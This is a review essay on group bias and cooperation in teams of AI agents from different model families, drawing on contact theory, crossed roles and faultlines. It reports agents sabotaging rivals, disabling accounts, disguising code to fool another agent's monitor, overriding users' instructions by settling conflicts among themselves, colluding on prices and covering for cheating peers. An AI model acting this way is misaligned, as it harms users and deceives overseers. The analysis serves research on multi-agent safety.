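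Allport's conditions explain less of the variation than expected. Pettigrew and Tropp found a stronger negative correlation between contact and prejudice in programmes designed to meet his conditions (−0.287) than in other studies (−0.204). But among these programmes, those rated as having only the support of authorities did as well as those that met two or more conditions. In Lowe's review, in-person programmes that met all four conditions had slightly smaller effects than average.

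Comparisons between studies are a weak test of Allport's conditions, because a programme in a school differs from one in an army in many other ways. Experiments that randomly vary one condition give Allport more support. Lowe describes one in Mexico, in which people spent ten minutes on a task with a supporter of a rival party. Some learned that both partners' answers would count equally towards their reward, and others that only one partner's would. Both versions made people more tolerant at first, but the effect lasted only when the partners had equal status.

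### Teammates and strangers

Mousa (2020), in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, tested whether goodwill towards teammates extends to other people. She organised football leagues for Christians whom Islamic State had driven from their homes. Each team received three extra players, and chance decided whether these were Muslims or fellow Christians. Christians with Muslim teammates were:

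- 13 percentage points more likely to say they would join a mixed team next season
- 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim on another team to receive a sportsmanship prize
- 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims six months later.

Mousa found that, away from the pitch, the same players were not clearly more likely to use a voucher at a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul, attend a mixed social event, or give their survey payment to a charity that served both religions. Contact seems to have changed how players treated acquaintances but not strangers. Effort may explain part of the difference, since using the voucher required a 40-minute drive, while voting for a prize took only a moment.

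In *Types of Contact* (Lowe, 2021), Indian men joined single-caste or mixed-caste cricket teams. Those with teammates from other castes made more friends across caste lines, favoured their own caste less, and picked about 50% more players from other castes for a future match. Playing against other castes generally had the opposite effect, which supports Allport's emphasis on common goals. Sharing a team helped about as much whether Lowe paid the team for individual or team performance. Some men outside the team also benefited, but less.

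Scacco and Warren (2018), in *Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?*, studied 849 young Christian and Muslim men in Kaduna, a Nigerian city with a history of religious riots. Some took a 16-week computer course in a mixed class, some took it in a class of their own religion, and others took no course. Prejudice did not change. In games played for money, men from mixed classes discriminated less than men from single-religion classes. Most of this difference arose because men from single-religion classes discriminated more than men who had taken no course, while men from mixed classes discriminated only slightly less than that group.

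Sixteen weeks among their own group may therefore have made these men more partial to it. This does not seem to be a general rule, since Lowe found no clear effect of in-group contact across five experiments. It is still a reason to compare mixed teams of agents both with teams drawn from a single family and with agents that do no joint work. A developer who made only the first comparison could mistake harm done by single-family teams for a benefit of mixed ones.

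In the few experiments in Lowe's review that measured both kinds of outcome, effects were 0.14 to 0.2 standard deviations smaller for the out-group in general than for outcomes that included the people met. Some recent trials found that contact made people less willing to meet strangers. *Intergroup Contact, Empathy Training, and Refugee-Native Integration* (Mousa, Naumann and Scacco, 2025) reports a trial that brought Lebanese and Syrian young people together in Lebanon. According to Lowe, those in mixed classes became less prejudiced over twelve weeks but were 5 percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture. They may have had enough contact for a while.

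In another experiment in India that Lowe describes, Hindus worked for six days either with one Muslim or with a different Muslim each day. Those with a single partner formed stronger social and economic ties, while those with a series of partners changed their beliefs about Muslims in general more. Neither arrangement changed how participants behaved towards Muslims they had not met.

Psychologists disagree about whether people should be aware of group membership during contact. Marilynn Brewer and Norman Miller argued that contact works best when people deal with one another as individuals. Miles Hewstone and Rupert Brown argued that a good experience with one member improves people's opinion of the whole group only if they connect the experience with the group. On their view, people who couldn't see group labels would think better only of the members they had met.

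Agents may generalise more readily than people from the group members they know to strangers. Chen's agents favoured a newcomer who shared their label almost as much as they favoured familiar members of their group. If agents saw in the log that their group treated the other group well, they might treat its newcomers well too, as long as they could see the labels. They could extend a bad reputation to newcomers just as easily. Hiding the labels would prevent both, which seems safer unless the developer is confident that the joint work will go well.

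### What an agent keeps from a meeting

People usually remember colleagues without notes, but a language model normally does not change while it works. What an agent learns from contact with a peer therefore lasts only while the relevant text is in its current context or in a stored log it can read, unless someone trains the model further.

An agent can learn which peers to trust within a single context. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which a Claude agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four peers. One peer sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent, but the reports overlapped, so it could notice contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy on route choices fell to 0.62 for the Sonnet models, while Mythos 5, a more capable model, stayed near 0.85. The agent would lose what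 it had learned about the liar when the context ended.

A stored log lasts longer, but it only helps if the agent reads it again. In Chen's experiments, when agents could keep points for themselves, much of the favouritism on most models depended on the log. Without it, an agent could not tell a partner of ten rounds from a stranger with the same label.

Good experiences would be lost in the same way. An agent that can no longer see a log of even-handed reviews can judge only by the group label. A developer who relies on joint work to make reviewers fair therefore has to keep the record of that work, or the effect may end with the session.

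How the developer preserves agents' experience of working together also matters. Long logs may not fit into a model's context, so agents often work from summaries. If one agent in family B is careless, a summary such as "code from family B often fails its tests" would turn experience with that agent into a judgement about the whole family. Keeping each agent's results separate in the summary would avoid this.

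Logs also make second-hand contact possible. Lowe mentions research on "extended contact", the idea that people may become more tolerant just from knowing that a member of their group has a close friend in another group. A developer could go further and give a new reviewer the full log of another agent's work with family B. The new reviewer might then behave as if it had done that work itself, but Chen's results suggest it would copy unfair decisions as readily as fair ones.

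Further training could make the effects of contact last without a log, but a change to the model would affect every agent that runs on the new version, including agents on unrelated tasks. Training on many approved changes from family B might also make the model lenient with everyone instead of fairer to B.

None of these forms of memory helps if the agents hardly interact. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in twelve hours. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files, but most of their changes never made it into the finished code. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided this largely by each working on their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files substantially and got most of their changes accepted. A common project can satisfy Allport's condition of a common goal without producing much cooperation.

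In a factory trial in West Bengal, which Lowe also describes, Arkadev Ghosh assigned Hindu workers to mixed or all-Hindu production teams. Mixing tended to improve Hindus' attitudes only in tasks that required continuous coordination, and those were also the tasks in which it reduced output. A developer may face a similar trade-off, because dividing the work so that agents never get in one another's way also removes most of the contact between them.

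### Three copies of one model with incompatible tasks

Contact can also occur between agents whose goals conflict. In an experiment published on 13 August 2026, Anthropic assigned three copies of one Claude model to rewrite the same Python backend, the part of an application that runs on a server. One agent had to convert it to Rust, one to TypeScript and one to Go. Each had its own virtual machine, all three could change the program on a fourth, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model it tested.

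Agents on every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another. They disabled other agents' accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly searched for competing programs and shut them down. Some disguised their code. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program report that it was written in TypeScript, so the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would leave it alone.

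Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out, for example by removing their access rights |
| Passivity | All but one agent gave up |
| Truce | All three agreed to stop, or agreed on another way to settle the conflict |
| Not settled | The conflict was still going on when time ran out |

The results differed greatly between models. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly reached some settlement within two hours.

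The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because it describes only the end of each episode. In some episodes, one agent first won by force and later restored the others' access. Anthropic notes that Mythos models often locked the other agents out before resolving the conflict constructively. It concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating, and that they can take forceful action more quickly.

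Running on the same model did not prevent the conflict, so similarity alone is not enough. This is not evidence against recategorization, because agents that didn't know about one another could not have started with a shared identity. The experiment also had no rival groups, so it did not measure in-group favouritism. Kundu and colleagues' agents cooperated when the experimenters told them that they reasoned alike and each could gain from cooperation. Among the three agents in this conflict, similar reasoning may have made matters worse, because agents that respond to obstruction in the same way will all escalate. Elsewhere, Anthropic found that copies of one model in a repeated prisoner's dilemma all chose to defect at the same time, even though they could communicate.

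Communication played a part in many of the truces. Agents left messages in text files or in the notes attached to code changes. They explained their tasks, apologised for the sabotage, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. They had realised that the others were following conflicting instructions rather than acting out of hostility. This resembles two of the ways that contact reduces prejudice, according to contact theory: learning about the other group and taking its perspective. But the agents chose whether to write these messages. Communication may have ended the conflicts, or agents already inclined to stop may have been more likely to communicate.

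In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to choose a winner by holding a tournament to see which language performed best. They accepted this procedure even though their goals were incompatible, and it ended the fighting. However, it was not entirely neutral. In the episode that Anthropic describes most fully, the Rust agent proposed the contest after reasoning that Rust would probably win, and it looked for measures that would favour Rust but seem fair to the others.

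The Go and TypeScript agents lost, accepted the result and left the program to the Rust agent, abandoning their users' instructions. At least two of the three tasks had to fail, so the problem is that the agents made the choice themselves. None of the users had agreed that performance should decide which language to use, and a user might have preferred TypeScript because the rest of the company's code was written in it. If the agents instead call a truce by stopping to ask a human, the decision stays with the principals. Anthropic counts both kinds of truce, so a high rate of truces does not mean that the agents served their users well.

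Allport's fourth condition, the support of an authority, was missing from this experiment. Each agent had instructions from a user, but no one had told the agents who should decide if those instructions conflicted. Naming that person in every agent's instructions might not prevent the first acts of sabotage, but it would give the agents someone to ask before they settled the conflict themselves.

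## Roles that cut across group lines

A developer who brings agents from the two families together still has to assign their roles. Roles that cut across the families should keep a dispute about code from becoming a dispute between families. This draws on an idea from anthropology that overlapping ties stop a quarrel from splitting a community in two.

### Divided loyalties

In *The Nuer* (1940), the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described a people of southern Sudan who had no court that could enforce a settlement. When a man was killed, his paternal relatives had a duty to avenge him, yet many feuds ended with a payment of cattle. In the 1950s, another anthropologist, Max Gluckman, suggested that this was because Nuer men had to marry outside their own clan and many lived among people of other descent. A feud therefore set a man's relatives against his in-laws or neighbours, and those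 with ties to both sides pressed for a settlement. Gluckman thought such a society could hold together despite many quarrels because each quarrel divided people along a different line.

The psychologist Norman Miller applied the same reasoning to categories such as race and occupation. If two people differ in every category that matters to them, neither has a competing loyalty to reduce bias. The bias is sometimes weaker when they share one category.

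The Nuer who pressed for peace had marriages, cattle and their own safety to protect, but a reviewing agent has nothing like that at stake. If cross-cutting roles help agents, they probably do so by changing how agents classify one another or what they see one another do.

### Crossed categories in the laboratory

Jean-Claude Deschamps and Willem Doise tested the idea on schoolchildren in experiments published in 1978. In one, boys and girls judged how well the other children would do at pencil-and-paper games. When sex was the only category the experimenters mentioned, each sex expected its own members to do better. When they also called half the boys and half the girls "red" and the rest "blue", this bias disappeared.

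In *40 Years of Multiple Social Categorization*, Prati, Crisp and Rubini explain the result by similarity. A red boy and a red girl differ in sex but share a colour, so each seems less foreign to the other. But a red boy and a blue girl now differ in two ways, which could worsen relations between them. Psychologists call someone who differs in both categories a double out-group member.

Many later experiments found an additive pattern, in which people think better of someone for each category they share. Suppose an agent that writes code and belongs to family A gives its peers 2 extra points for a shared family and 2 for a shared role:

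| Peer | What the peer shares | Extra points |
|---|---|---|
| A writer | Family and role | 4 |
| A reviewer | Family | 2 |
| B writer | Role | 2 |
| B reviewer | Nothing | 0 |

Peers from family A get 3 extra points on average and peers from family B get 1. This 2-point gap is the same as it would be without roles, so crossing roles with families has not reduced family favouritism. But a researcher will find no bias when comparing an A reviewer with a B writer, and a gap of 4 points when comparing an A writer with a B reviewer.

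This helps explain why Mullen and colleagues (2001), in their meta-analysis *Crossed categorization versus simple categorization and intergroup evaluations*, found that crossing increased or decreased bias depending on how researchers defined it. According to Prati and colleagues, people showed less bias than usual towards those who shared one category with them, and more towards those who shared neither. Mullen and colleagues concluded that crossing "does not eliminate ingroup bias by any definition of the term". In an earlier meta-analysis, Urban and Miller (1998) looked for conditions that might explain why experiments disagreed, such as people's mood and whether they got to know one another as individuals.

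Crossing categories can also reduce how much people use them to sort others, without reducing their bias. *The crossed-categorization hypothesis* (2004) reports this result in two experiments. One crossed race with gender, and the other crossed relationship status with the size of a person's home town.

Adding more categories may work better. Prati and colleagues cite evidence that people can handle about four categories at once, and that with five or more they tend to stop sorting others into groups and judge each person individually. A language model can read ten labels in a message header as easily as two, so there is little reason to expect agents to have the same limit.

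### Crossed roles in working teams

The experiments that most resemble a coding team gave people jobs to do together. In 1993, Amy Marcus-Newhall and her colleagues put members of two groups into joint teams and assigned roles that either matched group membership or cut across it. People in teams with cross-cutting roles saw their teammates as more alike and showed less bias when they later handed out rewards. The perceived similarity seemed to explain the lower bias.

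A follow-up experiment used the same design but added procedures to both versions that were likely to make people dislike the task and give them fewer chances to get to know one another. The advantage of crossed roles disappeared. Because the experiment changed both things at once, the result does not show which mattered. Disliking a task has no obvious counterpart in agents, but getting to know a team-mate does, since agents that send each other only "approved" or "rejected" learn very little about one another.

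In *Cooperative Interaction and Intergroup Bias*, Bettencourt and Dorr (1998) tested whether crossing roles would also reduce bias when one group outnumbers the other, since minorities usually show more favouritism. They varied the groups' relative sizes and roles, and found that crossed roles reduced bias in both minorities and majorities. In another study, they controlled how much the two groups interacted, and crossed roles reduced bias even among people who had not interacted during the task.

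This suggests that knowing how the roles are distributed can be enough to reduce bias, and a developer can put that information in an agent's instructions. However, crossed roles made people notice their group less and identify with it less, and only the weaker identification accounted for the reduction in bias. If agents have no group identity to weaken, as Chen's results suggest, crossed roles may not reduce bias in them the way they did in people.

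Majorities do not always benefit either. Bettencourt, Molix and colleagues (2007), in *Numerical representation and cross-cut role assignments*, found that majority members had more favourable attitudes to the other group when roles were aligned. Crossed roles did less harm if the experimenters made the difference in numbers noticeable again. When they kept the roles aligned but made the majority's advantage less noticeable, majority attitudes worsened much as they had under crossed roles. Majority members apparently minded losing sight of their larger numbers more than they minded the crossed roles. An AI agent probably takes no comfort from belonging to a majority. But this result conflicts with the 1998 one, so even among people, crossed roles are not a dependable remedy in teams where one group outnumbers the other.

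### Measuring how far a team is split

Management researchers study the same problem by asking when a team's differences line up. In 1998, Dora Lau and Keith Murnighan introduced the term "faultline" for a line that divides a team into subgroups because several attributes coincide. Aligned roles can create a strong faultline. Lau and Murnighan expected strong faultlines to weaken a team's cohesion and make agreement harder.

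The usual measure of faultline strength, which Sherry Thatcher, Karen Jehn and Elaine Zanutto proposed in 2003, compares two quantities:

strength = the largest value, over all ways of splitting the team in two, of (variation between the subgroups ÷ total variation)

The total variation is the sum, over all members and attributes, of each member's squared distance from the team average. The variation between subgroups is the same sum, but with each member's values replaced by their subgroup's average. A team of *n* members can split into two subgroups in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways, so a team of eight has 127 possible splits.

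A team has eight agents, four from family A and four from family B. Four of the agents write code and four review it. If we score family A as 1 and family B as 0, and writers as 1 and reviewers as 0, both averages are 0.5, so every agent is 0.5 away from the average on both attributes. Squaring these distances and adding them up gives a total variation of 8 × 2 × 0.25 = 4.

If the roles are aligned, splitting the team by family also splits it by role. All members of a subgroup are identical, so the variation between subgroups is also 4 and the strength is 4/4 = 1. If the roles are fully crossed, a split by family still captures all the variation in family, which is 2. But each subgroup has two writers and two reviewers, the same mix as the whole team, so the split captures none of the variation in role. The strength is 2/4 = 0.5. A split by role gives the same figure, and no other split gives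 a higher one.

| Arrangement | A writers | A reviewers | B writers | B reviewers | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| One pair swapped | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.625 |
| Fully crossed | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

Swapping one pair of agents achieves three-quarters of the possible reduction. A developer can therefore weaken the faultline a good deal, at least as this formula measures it, while keeping most roles where they are.

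### Do strong faultlines do harm?

For several years the main evidence was *Demographic Faultlines* (Thatcher and Patel, 2011), a since-retracted meta-analysis of 39 studies covering 4,366 teams. It linked strong faultlines to more conflict, less cohesion and worse performance. Thatcher and Patel retracted it after finding errors that they believed might affect these conclusions (Retraction Watch, *Doing the right thing*).

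Thatcher, Meyer and colleagues (2024) returned to the question in *A meta-analytic integration of the faultlines literature*, with a much larger sample of 168 studies and 24,953 teams. They distinguish dormant faultlines, which are potential splits created when members' attributes coincide, from activated ones, which members actually experience as a split. Dormant faultlines had no direct link to performance or satisfaction overall, although they were associated with worse performance in laboratory studies. The harm came through activation. Once the researchers accounted for activation, teams with dormant faultlines even shared and used information better.

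The distinction fits what happened in Del Giudice and colleagues' games. Their unlabelled teams contained several model families but formed no factions, so the faultline was dormant, and adding a few words of text activated it.

A simulation suggests why such splits start so easily. *Why do faultlines matter?* (2007) models a team whose members influence one another, reject some of one another's views, like those who resemble them and dislike those who don't. Strong faultlines harmed the simulated teams even when members' initial opinions were unrelated to their demographic attributes. An agent team choosing among interchangeable leaders starts in a similar position, because no family has its own reason to prefer a particular candidate.

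In 2012, Ramón Rico and his colleagues tested crossed roles in 72 four-person teams in which gender coincided with field of study. They assigned roles that either matched this division or cut across it, and gave each team either one common goal or a separate goal for each subgroup. Teams with crossed roles performed better with a common goal than with separate ones, while the type of goal made little difference in teams with aligned roles. The researchers attributed the differences in performance to how well teams exchanged and used task information. These results suggest that a common goal has little effect without crossed roles, which may be one reason why it did not hold the labelled agent teams together.

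Other studies suggest that how a team organises its work also affects how much harm faultlines do. *Diversity faultlines, shared objectives, and top management team performance* (van Knippenberg, Dawson and colleagues, 2011) identifies shared objectives as one thing that reduces this harm. In *Structuring Reality through the Faultlines Lens*, Antino and Rico found that an activated faultline did less damage to members' sense of fair treatment when the team had a clear structure. In a team of AI agents, a clear structure could mean written rules about what a reviewer may reject and who settles a disagreement.

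### What role instructions have done in agent teams

No published experiment appears to have compared crossed roles with aligned roles in a team of AI agents from different groups. The existing evidence comes from studies of agents with either distinct roles or rival groups, but not both. Del Giudice and colleagues note that MARBLE, a 2025 benchmark for agent teams, assigns roles and fixes which agents can talk to each other. But its only measure of coordination is a grade from a language model.

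Anthropic varied the role instructions in its game-building experiment. One version of the prompt told agents to form teams and work together. Another specified the kinds of team to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. A "CEO hierarchy" version put one agent in charge and told the rest to take assignments from it. These instructions made little difference, and all three versions produced bad games that were slow, confusing and hard to learn.

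This is weak evidence that roles don't matter. If every game is bad, game quality can't reveal a modest improvement in teamwork. Anthropic also measured how many code changes the teams accepted and how much code agents shared, but its published figures average the three prompts together. And every agent in a team ran on the same model, so the roles couldn't cut across model families. The result does suggest that a role description may change little by itself. A developer who wants roles to affect how agents treat one another probably has to change who reviews whose work and who has permission to accept it.

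A role can also have unwanted effects. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) studied teams of agents that make clinical decisions, and concluded that giving the chair a persona makes the team's decisions more consistent but also more biased.

Agents may also take on roles that nobody assigned. When Anthropic gave 45 agents an identical prompt to look for security flaws in 15 software projects, the agents built their own tools and learned to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. In a mixed team, this could create a faultline by accident, because agents that run on the same model often make the same choice. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of the code the same name. If the agents from family A all prefer to write and those from family B all prefer to test, the division of roles will match the division between model families.

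Crossed roles may also improve agents' work less than people's. In Rico's experiment the gain came from sharing information better, and many agents share information poorly even without rival groups. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that everyone knew favoured the wrong option, and each agent held some of the facts that pointed to the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups on the other models. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time.

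### Crossing roles among agents

A developer who wants to try crossed roles should first list everything that sorts the agents into groups. Model family is the obvious one, but the company that owns an agent, its version or the tools it can use may also divide a team. The list of roles should cover permissions as well as titles. If two model families both supply reviewers but only one family's reviewers can merge code, that family still decides what goes into the main program.

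The developer then fills each combination of group and role as evenly as possible. In the team of eight, agents A1, A2, B1 and B2 could write while A3, A4, B3 and B4 review. At the next milestone the writers and reviewers swap, so every agent does both jobs. The developer has to make sure no agent reviews a change it wrote before the swap.

Rotating roles is easy, because an agent's role is mostly a paragraph in its instructions. But rotation is meaningless without a log, because A3 as a writer is then indistinguishable from A1 as a writer the week before. If the agents keep a record of what happened in both roles, a reviewer from family B that unfairly rejects A1's code may later have its own code reviewed by A1. That might encourage reviewers to be fair, but it might equally encourage them to go easy on one another.

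Crossing also gives the log more useful precedents. When all the writers come from A and all the reviewers from B, no agent sees A's code reviewed by A. If B rejects a lot of it, neither the developer nor the agents can tell whether the code is poor or the reviewing is biased. In the crossed team, reviewers from each family judge code from both, so a difference in standards may be visible in the log.

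What the agents can see matters as much as how their roles are arranged. A developer can check this by applying the faultline formula only to visible attributes. Suppose the roles are fully crossed with model family, but message headers show only the family. A split by family then captures all of the visible variation, and the strength is back to 1, because the agents have no way to notice the crossed roles. Showing roles and hiding families also gives 1, with the split now between writers and reviewers. Showing both gives 0.5. Showing neither leaves no visible attribute to split on, which is the safest choice when agents can do their work without that information.

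### Where crossing gets difficult

Developers often mix model families because the families are good at different things. Suppose family B catches 90% of faults in review and family A catches 70%. The team catches 90% if B does all the reviewing, but only 80% if the families share it equally. Crossing roles is then worthwhile only if the bias it removes was doing more harm than the ten-point drop in faults caught.

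Even so, there is an argument for sharing the reviews among model families. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that agents built on similar models can fail on the same inputs. If all reviewers come from family B, a fault that B tends to overlook is likely to get past all of them. That 90% is an average, so there may be a kind of fault that B almost never catches.

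A team can also keep each family in the role it does best and mix the families on another attribute, such as project. In the team of eight, A could do all the writing and B all the reviewing, while half of each family works on the payment system and half on the search page. Adding this third attribute raises the total variation from 4 to 6. A split by family still accounts for the variation in family and role, but not in project, so the strength falls from 1 to 4/6, or about 0.67. Agents from both families would then share a project, which is probably a more natural thing to have in common than a job title.

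Roles are harder to cross fully in small teams. With three agents from each family, three writers and three reviewers, one family must supply two writers and the other only one. The strength is then about 0.56, which is hardly worse than 0.5. With four writers and two reviewers, each family can supply two writers and one reviewer, so knowing an agent's family reveals nothing about its role. A single reviewer must come from one family, so the developer can cross the roles only over time, by rotating the job between families.

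The most awkward problem is that role names are labels too. In Lei and colleagues' experiments, a persona such as "software engineer" was enough to make agents trust similar peers over dissimilar ones. This favouritism was stronger on questions without a definite right answer, and much of code review consists of such questions, such as whether a function is readable. Colour labels split Del Giudice and colleagues' teams, so "writer" and "reviewer" could presumably split a team too.

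If that happens, code review is a bad place for crossed roles. The writer and the reviewer of a change always hold different roles, so when they also come from different families, each is a double out-group member to the other, the position in which people fare worst. With aligned roles, this is true of every review. In the fully crossed team, it is true of 8 of the 16 possible pairs of writer and reviewer, and the other 8 share a family. If a developer sends every change to a reviewer from the other family, to catch more errors or to make collusion harder, the share of reviews between double out-group members goes back up to 100%.

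Dropping the two job titles avoids this. If every agent both writes and reviews, and its instructions describe reviewing as a task, not an identity, writers and reviewers no longer form separate groups. The developer can still mix the two model families by assigning agents from both to each part of the program. If a B agent then reviews an A agent's change to the payment system, the two agents share a job and a project and differ only in model family.

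## How a shared identity can support collusion

A writer and a reviewer that share a job, a project and perhaps a team name have less reason to treat each other as outsiders. This may make the reviewer too lenient, as people were towards their own group in Yan Chen and Sherry Li's experiment. If the agents start hiding each other's mistakes from the developer, they are colluding, which means cooperating at the expense of their principal or someone else.

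A shared identity makes people care more about others in the group, so its effect depends on who is left outside. The name "Team Orion" may lead agents from families A and B to see each other as members of one group while still seeing the developer as an outsider.

### When a reviewer reports a fault

The following model illustrates the argument with made-up numbers. It is not a theory of how language models decide. A reviewer has found a fault in a peer's code and can report it to the principal or keep quiet. It reports the fault if

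*r* + *hB* > *aL*

Here *B* is what the principal gains from the report and *L* is what the peer loses. The reviewer gives weight *h* to the principal's gain and weight *a* to the peer's loss. Everything else that favours reporting, such as an instruction to do so, goes into *r*. Suppose that *r* = 1 and *B* = *L* = 10:

| Situation | *h* | *a* | *r* + *hB* | *aL* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
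| No shared identity | 0.3 | 0.2 | 4 | 2 | Reports |
| Identity covers only the agents | 0.3 | 0.6 | 4 | 6 | Stays silent |
| Identity also covers the principal | 0.6 | 0.6 | 7 | 6 | Reports |

When the identity covers only the agents, the reviewer stays silent because it now cares more about its peer, even though it cares about the principal as much as before. A developer who measured the agents' concern for the principal before and after naming the team would find no change, and might wrongly conclude that the name was harmless.

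Including the principal solves the problem here because the principal and the peer have equal amounts at stake. It can fail when their stakes are unequal. Suppose the fault is minor (*B* = 2), but a report would get the peer shut down (*L* = 10). A reviewer with *h* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.1 reports the fault, because 1.6 is more than 1. If a new identity that includes everyone adds 0.3 to both weights, the reviewer stays silent, because 2.2 is less than 4.

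### Joint dishonesty among people

*Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* describes a 2015 experiment in which Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi gave pairs of people a chance to lie for each other. In each of 20 rounds, player A privately rolled a die and reported the number, then player B did the same. If the two reports matched, each player earned that number in euros, but the experimenters paid out only one round, which a computer picked at random.

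Two honest players match one time in six and earn an average of €0.58 a round. The average rises to €3.50 if A is honest and B repeats A's number, and to €6 if both always report a six. The numbers people reported were extremely far from what honest rolls would produce, and much further than when people played only for themselves. Wouda and colleagues later repeated the main condition and found a similar but smaller effect. In *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty*, Du, Ma and colleagues (2021) had pairs sit face to face and again found more dishonesty than among people working alone.

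The players shared a payoff, but the experimenters did nothing to make them feel like a group. *Why people engage in corrupt collaboration* (2023) describes the choice as a conflict between honesty and building a reciprocal relationship. On this view, B's lie is a favour, which A can return by reporting a higher number in the next round. This explanation is closer to Yamagishi's account of favouritism than to social identity theory.

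Psychologists use the term "unethical pro-organizational behaviour" for unethical acts that benefit one's organisation, such as hiding a product's defects from customers. *The Dark Side of Organizational Identification* (2020) argues that employees who identify strongly with their employer are willing to disregard moral standards to protect it, at the expense of everyone else with a stake in it.

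Employees who acted unethically for their organisation also did slightly more of the helpful work that nobody requires of them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.23 between the two in *Unethical pro-organizational behavior and actors’ work attitudes, behaviors, and performance*, which combined 55 studies of 18,074 people. A developer therefore shouldn't take an agent's helpfulness towards its team as a sign that it will be honest with outsiders.

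Identifying with a wider group may instead discourage collusion. Employees sometimes cover for a supervisor in ways that harm the firm. In *Re-examine the influence of organizational identification on unethical pro-supervisor behavior*, Sun, Shi and Wang (2022) argue that employees who identify with the whole organisation are less likely to do this because they feel an obligation to it. They expect the effect to be weaker where employees think the organisation runs on cronyism. In the reporting model, the obligation raises *h*. But the study's evidence comes from an online survey of 578 people, who may not report their own misconduct accurately.

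### Price agreements and alliances among agents

Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game. Every agent paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. Customers in this kind of game buy from the cheapest seller, so competition should push the price down to cost. Agents with a private channel began colluding almost immediately. One told the others in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Agents with no direct way to communicate also colluded, by matching one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

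Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, ran a similar game with three sellers, ten rounds and a cost of 10 per sale. Each seller posted a price and could send the others a short message. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices drifted upwards or if the winning price stayed at 15 or more. They tried three prompts, with five runs of each:

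| Prompt | Collusive runs |
|---|---|
| Rules and the goal of maximising profit | 1 of 5 |
| Also advice to value long-term returns | 0 of 5 |
| Also a patient, reward-seeking persona | 3 of 5 |

Huang and colleagues suspect that the persona encouraged collusion, but the evidence is weak. Even if the persona made no difference to sellers who already had the long-term advice, all three collusive runs would fall in the persona condition by chance one time in twelve.

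Neither experiment gave the sellers a group identity. They didn't need one, because a seller that expects retaliation can earn more by keeping its price high. Suppose three sellers with a cost of 10 all charge 15. They share a profit of 5 in each round, so each earns about 16.7 over ten rounds. A seller that charges 14.99 in the first round earns almost 5 in that round, but next to nothing afterwards if the others cut their prices to cost. Undercutting does pay in the last round, when nobody can retaliate, and sellers who all foresee this might start undercutting earlier.

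Another of Huang and colleagues' experiments comes closer to showing a group forming. Agents A, B and C each needed the same processor for ten hours, split into a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage. Only 20 hours were available at a low price, enough for two of the three jobs. An agent that finished a stage went to the back of the queue and could move one other agent to the front.

Agent A did this in four of six trials, always for C. B was already next in line, so moving it forward would have changed nothing. In several trials A described the favour as a way of gaining an ally, and C often returned it. A and C talked like partners, but their partnership came from the rules of the queue. When favours were free, they tended to take turns until they had used all 20 cheap hours, and B could not finish its job. When each favour cost $80, the alliance lasted only until A had finished, and B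 got a turn.

### When the group excuses a cheater

Chen tested how agents respond when a member of their own group breaks the rules. The log showed one member cheating, and the agents could give up a point to disavow that member publicly. On 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, 96% to 100% of agents disavowed the cheater. Among the Claude models, Haiku 4.5 always did, Sonnet 5.5 did 12% of the time, and Opus 5.5 never did.

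In another version, the rest of the group excused the cheater, and the share of agents that paid fell to 44% on gpt-4.1, 42% on gpt-4o and 8% on o3. Of all the results in the agent experiments, this one most resembles a team protecting one of its members. But a stronger group identity doesn't explain it, because agents on most models reported feeling less attached to the group after it excused the cheater. On these three models, agents went along with the group while thinking worse of it. An agent might therefore keep its team's secrets just because the others do, without any loyalty to them.

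Agents also responded to something like a bribe. Agents running on gpt-5.6-terra gave a cheater nothing when they next divided ten points, but gave 5.6 points to one who had shared the winnings with the group. The gpt-4.x models, the "mini" models and o3 were also more lenient towards cheaters from their own group, giving them 1 to 4.3 points more than they gave cheaters from the other group.

When the group openly condemned the cheater, agents on some of the stronger models regained much of their attachment to the group, but fewer of them then paid to disavow the cheater themselves (67%, down from 100%). They may have treated the group's condemnation as enough. A developer who wants every reviewer to report faults independently should therefore be careful about letting reviewers see others' complaints first.

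A public reprimand can also repair trust inside a group. In another of Chen's scripts, two members of an agent's own group mistreated it for five rounds while the rest went along. Then either nothing happened, the two apologised, they returned the points they had taken, or the rest of the group reprimanded them. By round 30, agents on gpt-5.6-terra favoured their own group by the following amounts:

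| What followed the mistreatment | Favouritism towards the group |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 |
| Apology | 6.1 |
| Return of the points | 6.9 |
| Reprimand by the rest of the group | 9.3 |

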